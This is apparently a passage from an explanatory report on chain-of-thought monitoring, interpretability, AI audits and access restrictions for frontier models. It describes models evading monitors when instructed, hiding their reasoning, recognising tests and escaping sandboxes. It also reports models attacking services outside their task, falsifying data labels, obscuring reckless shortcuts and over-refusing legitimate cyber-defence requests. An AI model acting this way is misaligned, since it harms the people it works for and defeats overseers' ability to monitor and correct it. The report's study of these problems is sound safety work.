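The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real cases that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of innocent cases that it does not flag. A monitor that guesses at random scores 0.25, and one that flags everything scores 0.

Unlike more common measures such as F1, g-mean² doesn't depend on how often a model misbehaves, so it is suitable for comparing models that misbehave at different rates. Suppose a monitor correctly judges 99 per cent of transcripts with cheating and 99 per cent of those without. If 500 of 1,000 transcripts contain cheating, nearly all its flags are right. If only ten do, it raises about ten true alarms and ten false ones. Its F1 score falls from 0.99 to about 0.66, although the monitor is no worse, while its g-mean²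 stays at 0.98. Anyone running the monitor still needs to know how many of its alarms will be false, which g-mean² doesn't measure.

Intervention evaluations need a different TPR because nobody can tell which individual answers the change caused. Let p₁ be the share of answers that match a hint when the model sees it, and p₀ the share that match without it. At least this fraction of the matching answers must be due to the hint:

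(p₁ − p₀) / p₁

If p₁ is 0.85 and p₀ is 0.25, the fraction is about 0.71. A monitor that flags 71 per cent of the matching answers gets full marks, and one that flags half as many gets half. Unlike the simple hint test, this scoring doesn't count chance matches as omissions, but it is lenient. In Guan and colleagues' example, the hint caused 94 per cent of the matches, so a monitor could miss about a quarter of those and still get full marks.

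### Reasoning length, reinforcement learning and model size

Longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor. A monitor that read only the chain of thought did much better than one that saw only actions and final answers, and a monitor that saw everything usually did best. Most models scored fairly well, except on a test of sycophancy, in which a model judges whether the author of a personal anecdote was in the wrong and tends to side with the user. Monitors also missed cases in which a model falsely claimed to have finished a task after its tools had failed. Guan and colleagues suggest that such a lie needs no written reasoning. The theory of unwritten computation predicts this weakness in monitoring.

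The team tracked monitorability during two large reinforcement learning runs, for o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max. Average monitorability rose early in both runs and then mostly held steady, apart from a considerable dip midway through the second. It largely rose and fell with the length of the chains of thought. The researchers concluded that reinforcement learning did not materially reduce monitorability at its current scale, but stressed that this conclusion rested on two runs.

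They also checked that their tests could detect a decline. When they rewarded a model for writing reasoning that revealed little about its later actions, its score fell sharply, mainly because the text became very short. Penalising it only for mentioning three specific topics lowered the score on just one of the 13 evaluations, so a smaller suite could easily have missed the change.

Larger models might be harder to monitor because they can do more within each token. OpenAI trained a series of models across a hundredfold range of pretraining compute and compared them at equal levels of ability. A small model that reasoned for longer could nearly match the capability of a large one that reasoned briefly, and was considerably easier to monitor. Using the small model this way requires extra computation and slightly lowers capability, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. It trained each size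 only once, and the medium-sized model did not fit the trend, so the size of the tax is uncertain.

Monitors also improved when the researchers continued the original conversation with follow-up questions about the model's behaviour, such as whether it had used the hint. They improved most when they could read the new chain of thought as well as the answer, because the models disclosed more in their reasoning than in their answers.

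### Control over the reasoning text

All these results depend on models writing their reasoning without tailoring it to a monitor. OpenAI therefore also measures controllability, the share of cases in which a model follows an instruction about how to write its chain of thought, such as avoiding certain words or using only lower-case letters. A low score is reassuring because a model that can't follow such instructions would probably also struggle to hide its reasoning.

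According to Bishop (2026), OpenAI researchers tested 13 reasoning models on more than 13,000 such tasks in March 2026, and the models scored only between 0.1 and 15.4 per cent. Models often noticed partway through that they were breaking the instruction but continued anyway.

Six months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a very different result. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tested Astra before release, found a similar change:

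| Measurement | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllability, for chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens (OpenAI) | 1.7% | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Controllability (AISI) | not given | 48% | 93% |
| Length of mathematics problem, in minutes, that the model solves half the time without written reasoning (AISI) | not given | 3.6 | 30.9 |

OpenAI compares texts of similar length because long texts are harder to control and Astra tends to write shorter ones, so some of its advantage would otherwise come from brevity. The 60.9 per cent figure therefore applies only to one range of lengths and is not directly comparable with the 15.4 per cent from March. The increase is unlikely to come from one unusual test, because it was consistent across three sets of questions and eight types of instruction, and AISI's separate measurement supports it.

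In one of OpenAI's examples of this control, Astra was told to think about anything except the trivia question it had to answer. It described a mug on a sunlit desk and then answered correctly, while GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol discussed the instruction and the question. Astra could fill the text with something else because recalling a fact takes little or no written reasoning. This makes the figures in the table's last row important, since they suggest that the range of problems Astra can solve without written reasoning has grown considerably. AISI cautions that Astra may have seen some of the mathematics problems in training, which would inflate its result.

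### The fall in Astra's monitorability

Astra was also harder to monitor when it hadn't been asked to hide anything. Its chain of thought revealed less than GPT-5.6 Sol's at most lengths, and a monitor that could see everything also did worse on Astra. Most of the gap came from shorter chains of thought, some of them empty or nearly empty. The gap narrowed at greater lengths but remained in two evaluations.

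One of these was the test with a patient's own diagnosis. The diagnosis shifted Astra's answers, but its chain of thought contained a rationale that appeared independent of the diagnosis. Astra's final answers cited the patient's opinion more often than its predecessor's had. Young found the opposite in open models, which disclosed more in their reasoning than in their answers. A company that monitors only Astra's chain of thought would miss these citations.

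Some differences in the scores reflect the monitor's mistakes rather than differences between the models. On the impossible programming tasks, Astra's higher score for actions alone came mainly from false alarms about GPT-5.6 Sol, whose transcripts looked suspicious even when it had not cheated. OpenAI found this by reading the transcripts, and the average scores alone would not have revealed it.

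Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when instructed to, and it was generally better at this than GPT-5.6 Sol. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) notes that these findings come largely from adversarial tests, in which researchers push the model to evade monitoring. The company saw no evidence that Astra can conceal reasoning within apparently unrelated text, and it reports that Astra violates safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor.

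The first point fairly describes the evasion results but not the overall decline, since monitorability also fell in the ordinary tests. The second point has better support. OpenAI gave Astra mathematics problems that it could solve only by writing out its reasoning, and asked it to solve them unnoticed during programming work. A monitor that saw the full transcript and looked for such reasoning always found it. This is good evidence about tasks that need written steps, but this kind of monitoring offers no protection on other tasks, and Astra appears able to do many more tasks without written steps than earlier models could.

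Astra's controllability rose during reinforcement learning, which had not happened with previous models. OpenAI has not identified the cause, but it is fairly confident that its training did not directly reward or punish the content of the chain of thought to any significant degree. The December 2025 conclusion about reinforcement learning may have been right for the two runs it was based on, but it did not accurately predict what happened within a year.

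Forkast, a trade-press site, reported that Astra loops through its layers (recurrent depth) and that this makes its reasoning less legible. The system card's statement on architecture neither confirms nor denies the report. OpenAI is "quite confident" that architectural changes do not explain the rise in controllability. Those changes may still have contributed to Astra's ability to solve problems without written reasoning, which extra passes through the layers would increase most directly. OpenAI found that this ability and controllability rose together.

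The company accepts that if future models decline in the same way, it would soon be much less confident that it could detect many kinds of misbehaviour. It is investigating alternatives, including monitoring activations.

### Why faithfulness and monitorability need separate evidence

A monitor can fail on faithful reasoning text, for example because it can't read the language, so Astra's lower scores don't necessarily mean that its reasoning text had become less faithful.

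Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, argue that researchers often treat evidence for one of faithfulness and monitorability as evidence for the other. They distinguish both from whether the reasoning is visible at all and from whether researchers can trace a behaviour to a compact mechanism inside the model. They support the argument with two case studies of open models.

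In the first study, a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model analysed computer code for security flaws. Probes could detect from its activations whether its text included steps such as identifying a flaw. But the text was part of the model's input when the researchers recorded the activations, and classifiers that read only the text did about as well, so the probes' success was weak evidence that the text was faithful to the model's reasoning. When the researchers then removed the direction for identifying a flaw, the model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they removed random directions.

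Three OpenAI models then used the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer to judge whether each analysis was correct, partly correct or incorrect. They agreed with human experts only 42 per cent of the time, while always choosing "correct" would have matched the experts 53 per cent of the time. In one case, all three accepted a claim that null characters inside a piece of text would cause a memory error. The claim was wrong because all the functions involved stop reading at the same null character. Two human experts with the same material agreed with each other moderately well, so the material was enough to support better judgments.

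The second study used hints from an authority, such as a Stanford professor. In all 22 test cases, a monitor correctly identified whether the model had switched to the hinted answer. Seven attempts to use activation patching to find where in the model the hint had its effect failed. A successful monitor therefore doesn't show that anyone understands the mechanism or that the written reasoning is faithful.

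Both studies are weaker than the argument they support. In the first, removing the direction for identifying a flaw changed only slightly more verdicts than removing the most disruptive random direction, so the evidence that the model's text was faithful is weak. Judging a technical analysis is also much harder than noticing that a model has stated an intention to cheat. In the second, a rule that looked only at the final answer did as well as the monitor, so the chain of thought was not needed. Li and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and don't claim that the properties are independent. The experiments aren't needed to establish the logical point, but they add a case in which the monitor's own competence was clearly part of the problem, and longer or more explicit reasoning might not have fixed it.

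They propose that researchers list the links each claim about oversight depends on, from the model to its text, from the text to the output, and from both to the monitor, and mark each link as supported, unsupported or assumed. If a university wanted to audit a tutoring assistant, the second study would justify using the monitor to flag swayed answers in similar cases, but it would not justify showing students the chain of thought as an account of how the assistant reached its answer.

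By the same standard, the controllability tests support the claim that Astra can reshape its reasoning text when someone asks it to. Whether it does so unasked in ordinary use needs separate evidence. Stronger monitors may not remove the need for this distinction. Li and colleagues expect monitors to improve, but point out that agreement with human labels can no longer validate a monitor once it is better than the human labelers. Researchers would then need some other ground truth, such as running a reported exploit to see whether it works.

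### Reading transcripts after an incident

Written reasoning has been most useful for working out what to test after something has gone wrong. OpenAI's agents were working on difficult problems from ExploitGym, a set of offensive cybersecurity exercises, when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI then built a test from the hardest of these problems and added services that the model was not supposed to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, mounted a substantial attack on these services in 55.4 per cent of runs, while Astra never did.

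In 43 per cent of the reasoning texts sampled from GPT-5.6 Sol's runs on this test, the model speculated about whether other agents were present and could be contacted. Its actions alone could not have shown this. The investigation of the incident had raised the same concern. The figure for Astra was under 4 per cent, but Astra writes less and discloses less, so part of the drop could be due to what it leaves out. OpenAI has better evidence from a separate test of behaviour, in which agents found a simulated message board with improper instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52 per cent of runs and Astra in none.

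AISI's tests give a less favourable picture of Astra and show the limits of reading its chain of thought. Astra worked on simulated cybersecurity problems in an environment that appeared to have been connected to the internet by mistake. In 60 of 499 runs, it attacked simulated software projects outside its task. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. In runs chosen as likely to produce such behaviour, Astra always considered the limits of the task in its chain of thought, so it had not simply overlooked them.

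In its reasoning, Astra also often considered whether the environment was a simulation. If it attacked only when it had correctly recognised a simulation, the result would be much less worrying. But in earlier real incidents, other companies' models wrongly wrote that parts of their environment were simulated before going beyond their task, so a mistaken belief can accompany real harm. AISI doesn't yet know whether Astra's belief influenced its attacks. The transcripts suggest that it might have, but to test this, researchers have to change the belief and see whether the behaviour changes.

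Researchers can use activations to study whether a model recognizes that it is being tested, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Tools that translate activations into sentences, like those used in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, can also find recognition that the model's text never mentions. Both examples come from audits before release, but the same methods could help determine whether a model in a real incident thought it was in an exercise.

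Anthropic's latest models make this more pressing. Claude Mythos 5.2 came out on 9 November 2026 alongside Fable 5.2, which, as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains, is the same underlying model with stricter safeguards. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports the results of more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to confine the model. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. The share of scenarios in which each model used files or credentials from outside the sandbox was:

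| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 also expressed suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Some of the improvement could therefore be a response to the test, and Anthropic concedes that the suspicion makes real behaviour harder to predict. Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low, based on monitoring during training, internal transcripts, outside tests and interpretability research. Interpretability was therefore part of the evidence for releasing a model, though the list doesn't show how much the conclusion depended on it.

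### What self-reported evidence cannot show

A monitor's record in real use is weak evidence about the cases it missed. OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal programming tasks with both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, and its monitor found serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. The monitor reads the chain of thought, so if Astra discloses less there, the number of flags could fall even if its behaviour stayed the same. Tests that count actions, such as the one with the forbidden services, make it likely that at least some of the improvement is real, but they can't show how much of the drop in flags comes from better behaviour.

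Outside evaluations are also harder to interpret when a model suspects it is being tested. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1 per cent of samples at one setting and 50.6 per cent at the highest. In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Apollo does not regard the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence that Astra is aligned or misaligned. Apollo had three days for the work and could read the chain of thought on two of them.

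Outsiders who get only summaries of the reasoning have less evidence to work with, and AISI found that up to 80 per cent of the summaries were missing on long simulated cybersecurity tasks. AISI also did not complete its tests of how easily monitors could follow Astra as an agent, so it makes no claim about the model's overall monitorability. OpenAI's results in this area therefore lack independent confirmation, although AISI's measurements support those on controllability and unwritten reasoning.

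Six days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI revised the card's section on models that reason about how they will be graded, renamed one of the measures and removed a comparison plot that it considered confusing. Such corrections are reasonable, but they can make it harder to follow trends across one company's models. Figures from different companies are even less comparable, because each company designs its own scenarios and decides what counts as a violation.

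Companies also interpret their own results. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi tentatively agrees with Anthropic that the risk from misalignment remains low, but objects that the company gathers a great deal of data and then judges informally whether the model has crossed a threshold, without making clear what result would have changed its decision. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models might have stronger covert capabilities, and might recognise tests more often, than the company believes. Repeating the same tests would not remove either doubt, because a model that recognised the tests or hid its capabilities might produce the same results.

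## Understanding a model and restricting access to it

Anthropic lets the public use Claude Fable 5.2 because its safeguards block or limit work in risky areas such as cybersecurity and biology. It offers the same model with looser safeguards, Claude Mythos 5.2, only to vetted organisations. On a set of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6 per cent and Mythos 75.3. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes the gap to tasks where the safeguards were triggered. Because the two products share a model, an explanation of how it adds two numbers would apply to both. For the same reason, when Anthropic found a low level of misaligned behaviour in the earlier Mythos 5, it expected a similar level in Fable 5.

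Interpretability produces knowledge about what a model computes. An access restriction changes who can use the model, its weights or its reasoning text.

| | Interpretability | Access restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Question answered | How does the model produce this output? | Who may use the model, and for what? |
| Who acts | Researchers, inside or outside the company | The developer or a government |
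| What counts as success | The explanation correctly predicts new cases or the effect of a change | Permitted users can do their work and nobody else gets the capability |
| How it fails | The explanation is plausible but wrong, or leaves out something important | Someone steals the weights, gets round the safeguards or misuses permitted access, or the rules block legitimate work |

Suppose a company lets only 50 vetted security firms use a model whose workings nobody has studied. If the vetting is good, criminals can't use the model to break into banks. But the firms still don't know whether it will delete their files while trying to finish a task, because vetting only checks users' intentions, and the model could delete files even when those intentions are good.

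Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview, the first model in the Mythos class, heavily for coding and other work before and after the company gave it to a few outsiders. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all with early versions, which took reckless shortcuts and sometimes tried to obscure what they had done. Researchers had examined the model's internals and partly understood it, but restricting access to trusted people did not prevent the incidents. Anthropic advised its outside partners not to use the model where a reckless action could cause harm that was hard to reverse.

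The opposite case is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and study with any interpretability method. Anyone can also retrain it, and fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can undo almost all of a model's safety training. The developer could not take back the downloaded copies even if it fully understood the model. Interpretability might even make misuse easier, since someone who found the direction behind a model's refusals could subtract it.

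### Staged releases and vetted users

In a staged release, a developer gives a model to a small group first and widens access later. OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra in August 2026 because it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities after internal evaluations, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The journalist Greg Bensinger reported that OpenAI made Astra available to a limited set of customers on 3 September and promised a wider release within days.

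A delay gives the developer time to strengthen safeguards and gives everyone else time to repair software. Anthropic cited the need for time to make repairs when it withheld Mythos Preview in April. In the announcement that Willison (2026) quotes, the company claimed that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It also expected such capabilities to spread before long, so the restriction could only provide a delay.

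Anthropic gave the model to vetted users under a programme called Project Glasswing. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic extended access to over 40 other organisations, then to about 150 more. By late November 2026, security teams and life scientists could apply for Mythos 5.2 through separate verification programmes. By default, Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days for safety monitoring, so vetted users give up some privacy in return for access. Anthropic also sold a security product powered by Mythos 5.1 to all its enterprise customers, although only vetted users could work with the model itself.

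OpenAI lets the public use Astra, but it initially gave the model's full cyber capabilities only to a small group of testers and plans to extend them to more defenders through the Daybreak Blue programme. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that, with the right tools, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In one test, it built an attack that ran commands on a computer as soon as the browser opened a file.

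In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger thezvi supports Anthropic's decision and contrasts it with the delayed release of GPT-2. OpenAI held back GPT-2, which proved harmless, out of general caution, whereas Mythos Preview could have let any paying customer attack almost all the world's software. This is a good argument for a temporary restriction because it is based on flaws Mythos Preview had already found.

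The objections are mostly about who gets left out. Many defenders complained that frontier models refused their legitimate requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI responded with a more permissive version of GPT-5.6 Sol for vetted defenders. OpenAI concedes that Astra's safeguards cause more friction than it ultimately intends and can interrupt work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

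Another objection is that the company chooses the defenders. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that its testers included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but declined to name the organisations. Fortune also reports that OpenAI sees sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. The choices may still be sound, but outsiders can't check them without the organisations' names.

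Governments can also restrict access to a model. Mythos 5 was unavailable for a time in 2026, and Anthropic restored access for a set of US organisations after the US government lifted export controls on the model.

### Withheld weights and hidden reasoning

Anthropic and OpenAI do not publish the weights of their frontier models. Customers send prompts to a service, which lets the company monitor requests, refuse them or close an account. The company can do none of this once someone has a copy of the weights, which is partly why OpenAI encrypts its saved copies of Astra. Without the weights, outsiders can't apply white-box methods to these models, so most of what the public knows about their internals comes from the companies that sell them.

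Companies may also hide the chain of thought or show users only a summary. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, it gave three reasons for hiding the raw text: user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the text for signs of misbehaviour. Hiding the text can help keep it informative for the company, which could monitor it either way. A company that publishes the text has an incentive to train the model to make it presentable, and such training could remove the evidence a monitor needs.

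Outsiders lose some of that information. Li and colleagues distinguish four levels of access: a model's internal computation, its raw reasoning, a processed version such as a summary, and an explanation written for users. They argue that a summary can drop hesitations and corrections and make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. For example, "16. No, that can't be right. Perhaps 13?" might be summarized as the model calculating 13, with no sign of uncertainty. Their experiments used raw text from open models, so they don't show how often commercial summaries mislead in this way.

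Hidden reasoning also affected an outside evaluation of Astra. Apollo Research could not read the reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's immediate predecessor, so it had to use the older GPT-5.5 as the baseline for how often Astra mentioned being evaluated. At the same setting, the rate was 41.1 per cent for Astra and 27.7 per cent for GPT-5.5. Apollo could not tell whether the increase began with Astra or with Sol.

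### The access each method needs

| Method | Least access needed |
|---|---|
| Sending varied prompts to find a hidden behaviour; checking whether a hint changes the answer | Answer text |
| Monitoring a chain of thought; counting how often it mentions a hint | Reasoning text |
| Editing or resampling reasoning steps | Reasoning text, and permission to supply its opening |
| Measuring how much of a hint's effect passes through the text | Output probabilities, or many repeated answers |
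| Attention maps, probes and sparse autoencoders | Activations |
| Ablation, activation patching and steering | Activations, and permission to change them |
| Logit lens | Activations and the weights of the output matrix |
| Analysis of QK and OV circuits; attribution graphs | Weights and activations |
| Fine-tuning to see whether a harmful ability returns | Weights, or a service that adjusts them |

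An investigator can use the methods in the lower rows without holding a copy of the weights, because the developer can run the investigator's code and return the results.

A company can also use activations to enforce a restriction. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that use the model's activations to detect cyber abuse. Such a classifier needs only a signal that reliably accompanies abuse, so it can work without anyone understanding how the model would carry out an attack.

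### What should an auditor see?

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that outside auditors need more than the ability to send prompts and read replies. Their case runs roughly as follows:

1. A finite number of prompts can show that a model has a fault, but not that it has none.
2. Auditors have to guess which prompts to try, so they are likely to miss faults with an unusual trigger.
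3. White-box access lets them search more directly. They can use gradients to calculate which changes to a prompt push the model towards a failure, change activations to find failures that are hard to reach with a prompt, or fine-tune the model to reveal dormant abilities.
4. An audit that is supposed to give strong assurance should therefore include white-box access.

The paper also recommends "outside-the-box" access, which covers documents, training data and the company's own test results. These help auditors choose tests and trace a fault to its source. Published documents alone allow a more limited check. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, for instance, examines how transparent and verifiable Anthropic's reporting is, but doesn't evaluate the models directly.

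One of the paper's examples concerns sycophancy. If a classifier can't tell from the activations whether a user is liberal or conservative, this would be stronger evidence that the model doesn't tailor its answers to the user's politics than results from any set of prompts. In practice, a classifier would rarely fail, because the user's politics are in the prompt and some trace of them will nearly always be in the activations, whether or not the model uses it. Even if one classifier did fail, a better one might succeed.

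The argument is more convincing about attacks and fine-tuning. Researchers found several of the most effective attacks on closed models such as GPT-4 by developing white-box attacks on open models and then trying them on the closed ones. Evidence on interpretability tools since 2024 is mixed. In the 2025 auditing game, the one team that missed the hidden objective had neither the weights nor the training data, but the best tools in AuditBench needed only black-box access. These results give reason to doubt some white-box tools, but not to deny auditors white-box access, since auditors who have it can still send prompts.

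*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum auditors need. It carries less risk than stronger access, works with any model design and, the paper argues, guarantees results that match how the system would behave in practice. That guarantee fails if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic used white-box methods on Mythos Preview and found evidence, in about 29 per cent of transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests, that the model privately considered whether it was being tested. An auditor who saw only the model's text could have missed many of these cases. The paper leaves open when auditors need stronger access, but they may well need it for models that recognise tests.

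### Protecting the weights during an audit

Developers reasonably object to white-box audits because auditors might leak the weights or trade secrets. A leak could also help people misuse the model. Casper and colleagues propose technical, physical and legal protections that they think could reduce this risk to about the level companies already accept from ordinary practices.

The technical option is structured access through an interface that runs an auditor's analysis without letting the auditor copy the weights. In one version, the auditor gets full access to a mock model, develops tests on it, and submits them for the company to run on the real one. It is hard to decide which results are safe to return. If the interface reports that an activation is 4 and that its product with a certain weight is 2, the auditor can divide to learn that the weight is 0.5. With enough such results, the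 auditor could reconstruct the model. But sharing a small subset of the weights directly would probably do little harm. The paper therefore suggests letting a developer object to a particular request and have someone rule on it.

Auditors could also work on site, in a secure room with full access. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear facilities this way, with over 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. Legal protections could follow those in financial auditing, such as confidentiality agreements and rules against conflicts of interest. Casper and colleagues argue that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because AI companies regularly recruit from their rivals. This is plausible, although an auditor who inspects several rivals poses a risk that an employee of one company doesn't.

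Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised something similar to on-site inspection. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to embed outside evaluators and committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. To learn more than Apollo could in three days, embedded evaluators would need enough time, the raw reasoning text of earlier models as well as new ones, and permission to run their own experiments on activations. The public would benefit most if the evaluators could also publish their findings without the company's approval.

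### What the EU AI Act allows

Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can legally require the provider of a general-purpose AI model to supply documents and information. If that information is not enough to judge whether the provider complies with the law, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model itself. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

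For such an evaluation, it can request access to the model through programming interfaces or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers took effect in August 2026.

The article does not mention weights, activations or raw chains of thought. The phrase "further appropriate technical means" seems broad enough to cover them, but a provider could argue that a programming interface is sufficient. The article does explicitly mention source code, but this is less useful for interpretability than it sounds, because the code describes how to train and run the network, while nearly everything the network has learned is in the weights.

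### Has inspection ever decided a release?

Before allowing wide internal use of Mythos Preview in February 2026, Anthropic held the model back for 24 hours while a team from alignment, interpretability and security ran about a dozen sets of tests. In one set, the team suppressed the model's recognition that it was being tested. The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead.

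The review missed the most worrying behaviour, which appeared only during monitored internal use. Anthropic says that the tests put too little pressure on the model in long-running tasks and that the short deadline drew attention to the most obvious failures. White-box methods were more useful afterwards. When researchers analysed examples of unwanted behaviour, they regularly found internal representations of rule-breaking or concealment, even where the written reasoning showed no clear sign of either.

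Anthropic later withheld the model from the public for a different reason. According to the system card, the decision was largely due to the model's cyber capabilities, and the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing severe risks, did not require it. Likewise, OpenAI slowed Astra's release because of what the model could do in cyber evaluations, not because of anything researchers found in its activations.

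OpenAI found that Astra was harder to monitor but still released it, citing better results in behavioural tests. For Mythos 5.2, interpretability was only part of the evidence.

In these published records, findings from inspection informed decisions about release, but no finding decided one alone. Companies may have discussed such findings in private, and quietly retraining a model after an inspection would leave little public trace. The closest thing to a restriction based on inspection is that OpenAI does not plan to offer a setting that lets users run Astra without any written reasoning. The system card mentions this while explaining why the model's ability to work without such reasoning is a concern for monitoring, but does not explicitly give that concern as the reason.

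OpenAI also says that it will not accept a further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it has new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. OpenAI does not specify the limit in the card. If OpenAI set one in advance and published it, a measurement of monitorability could block a release.
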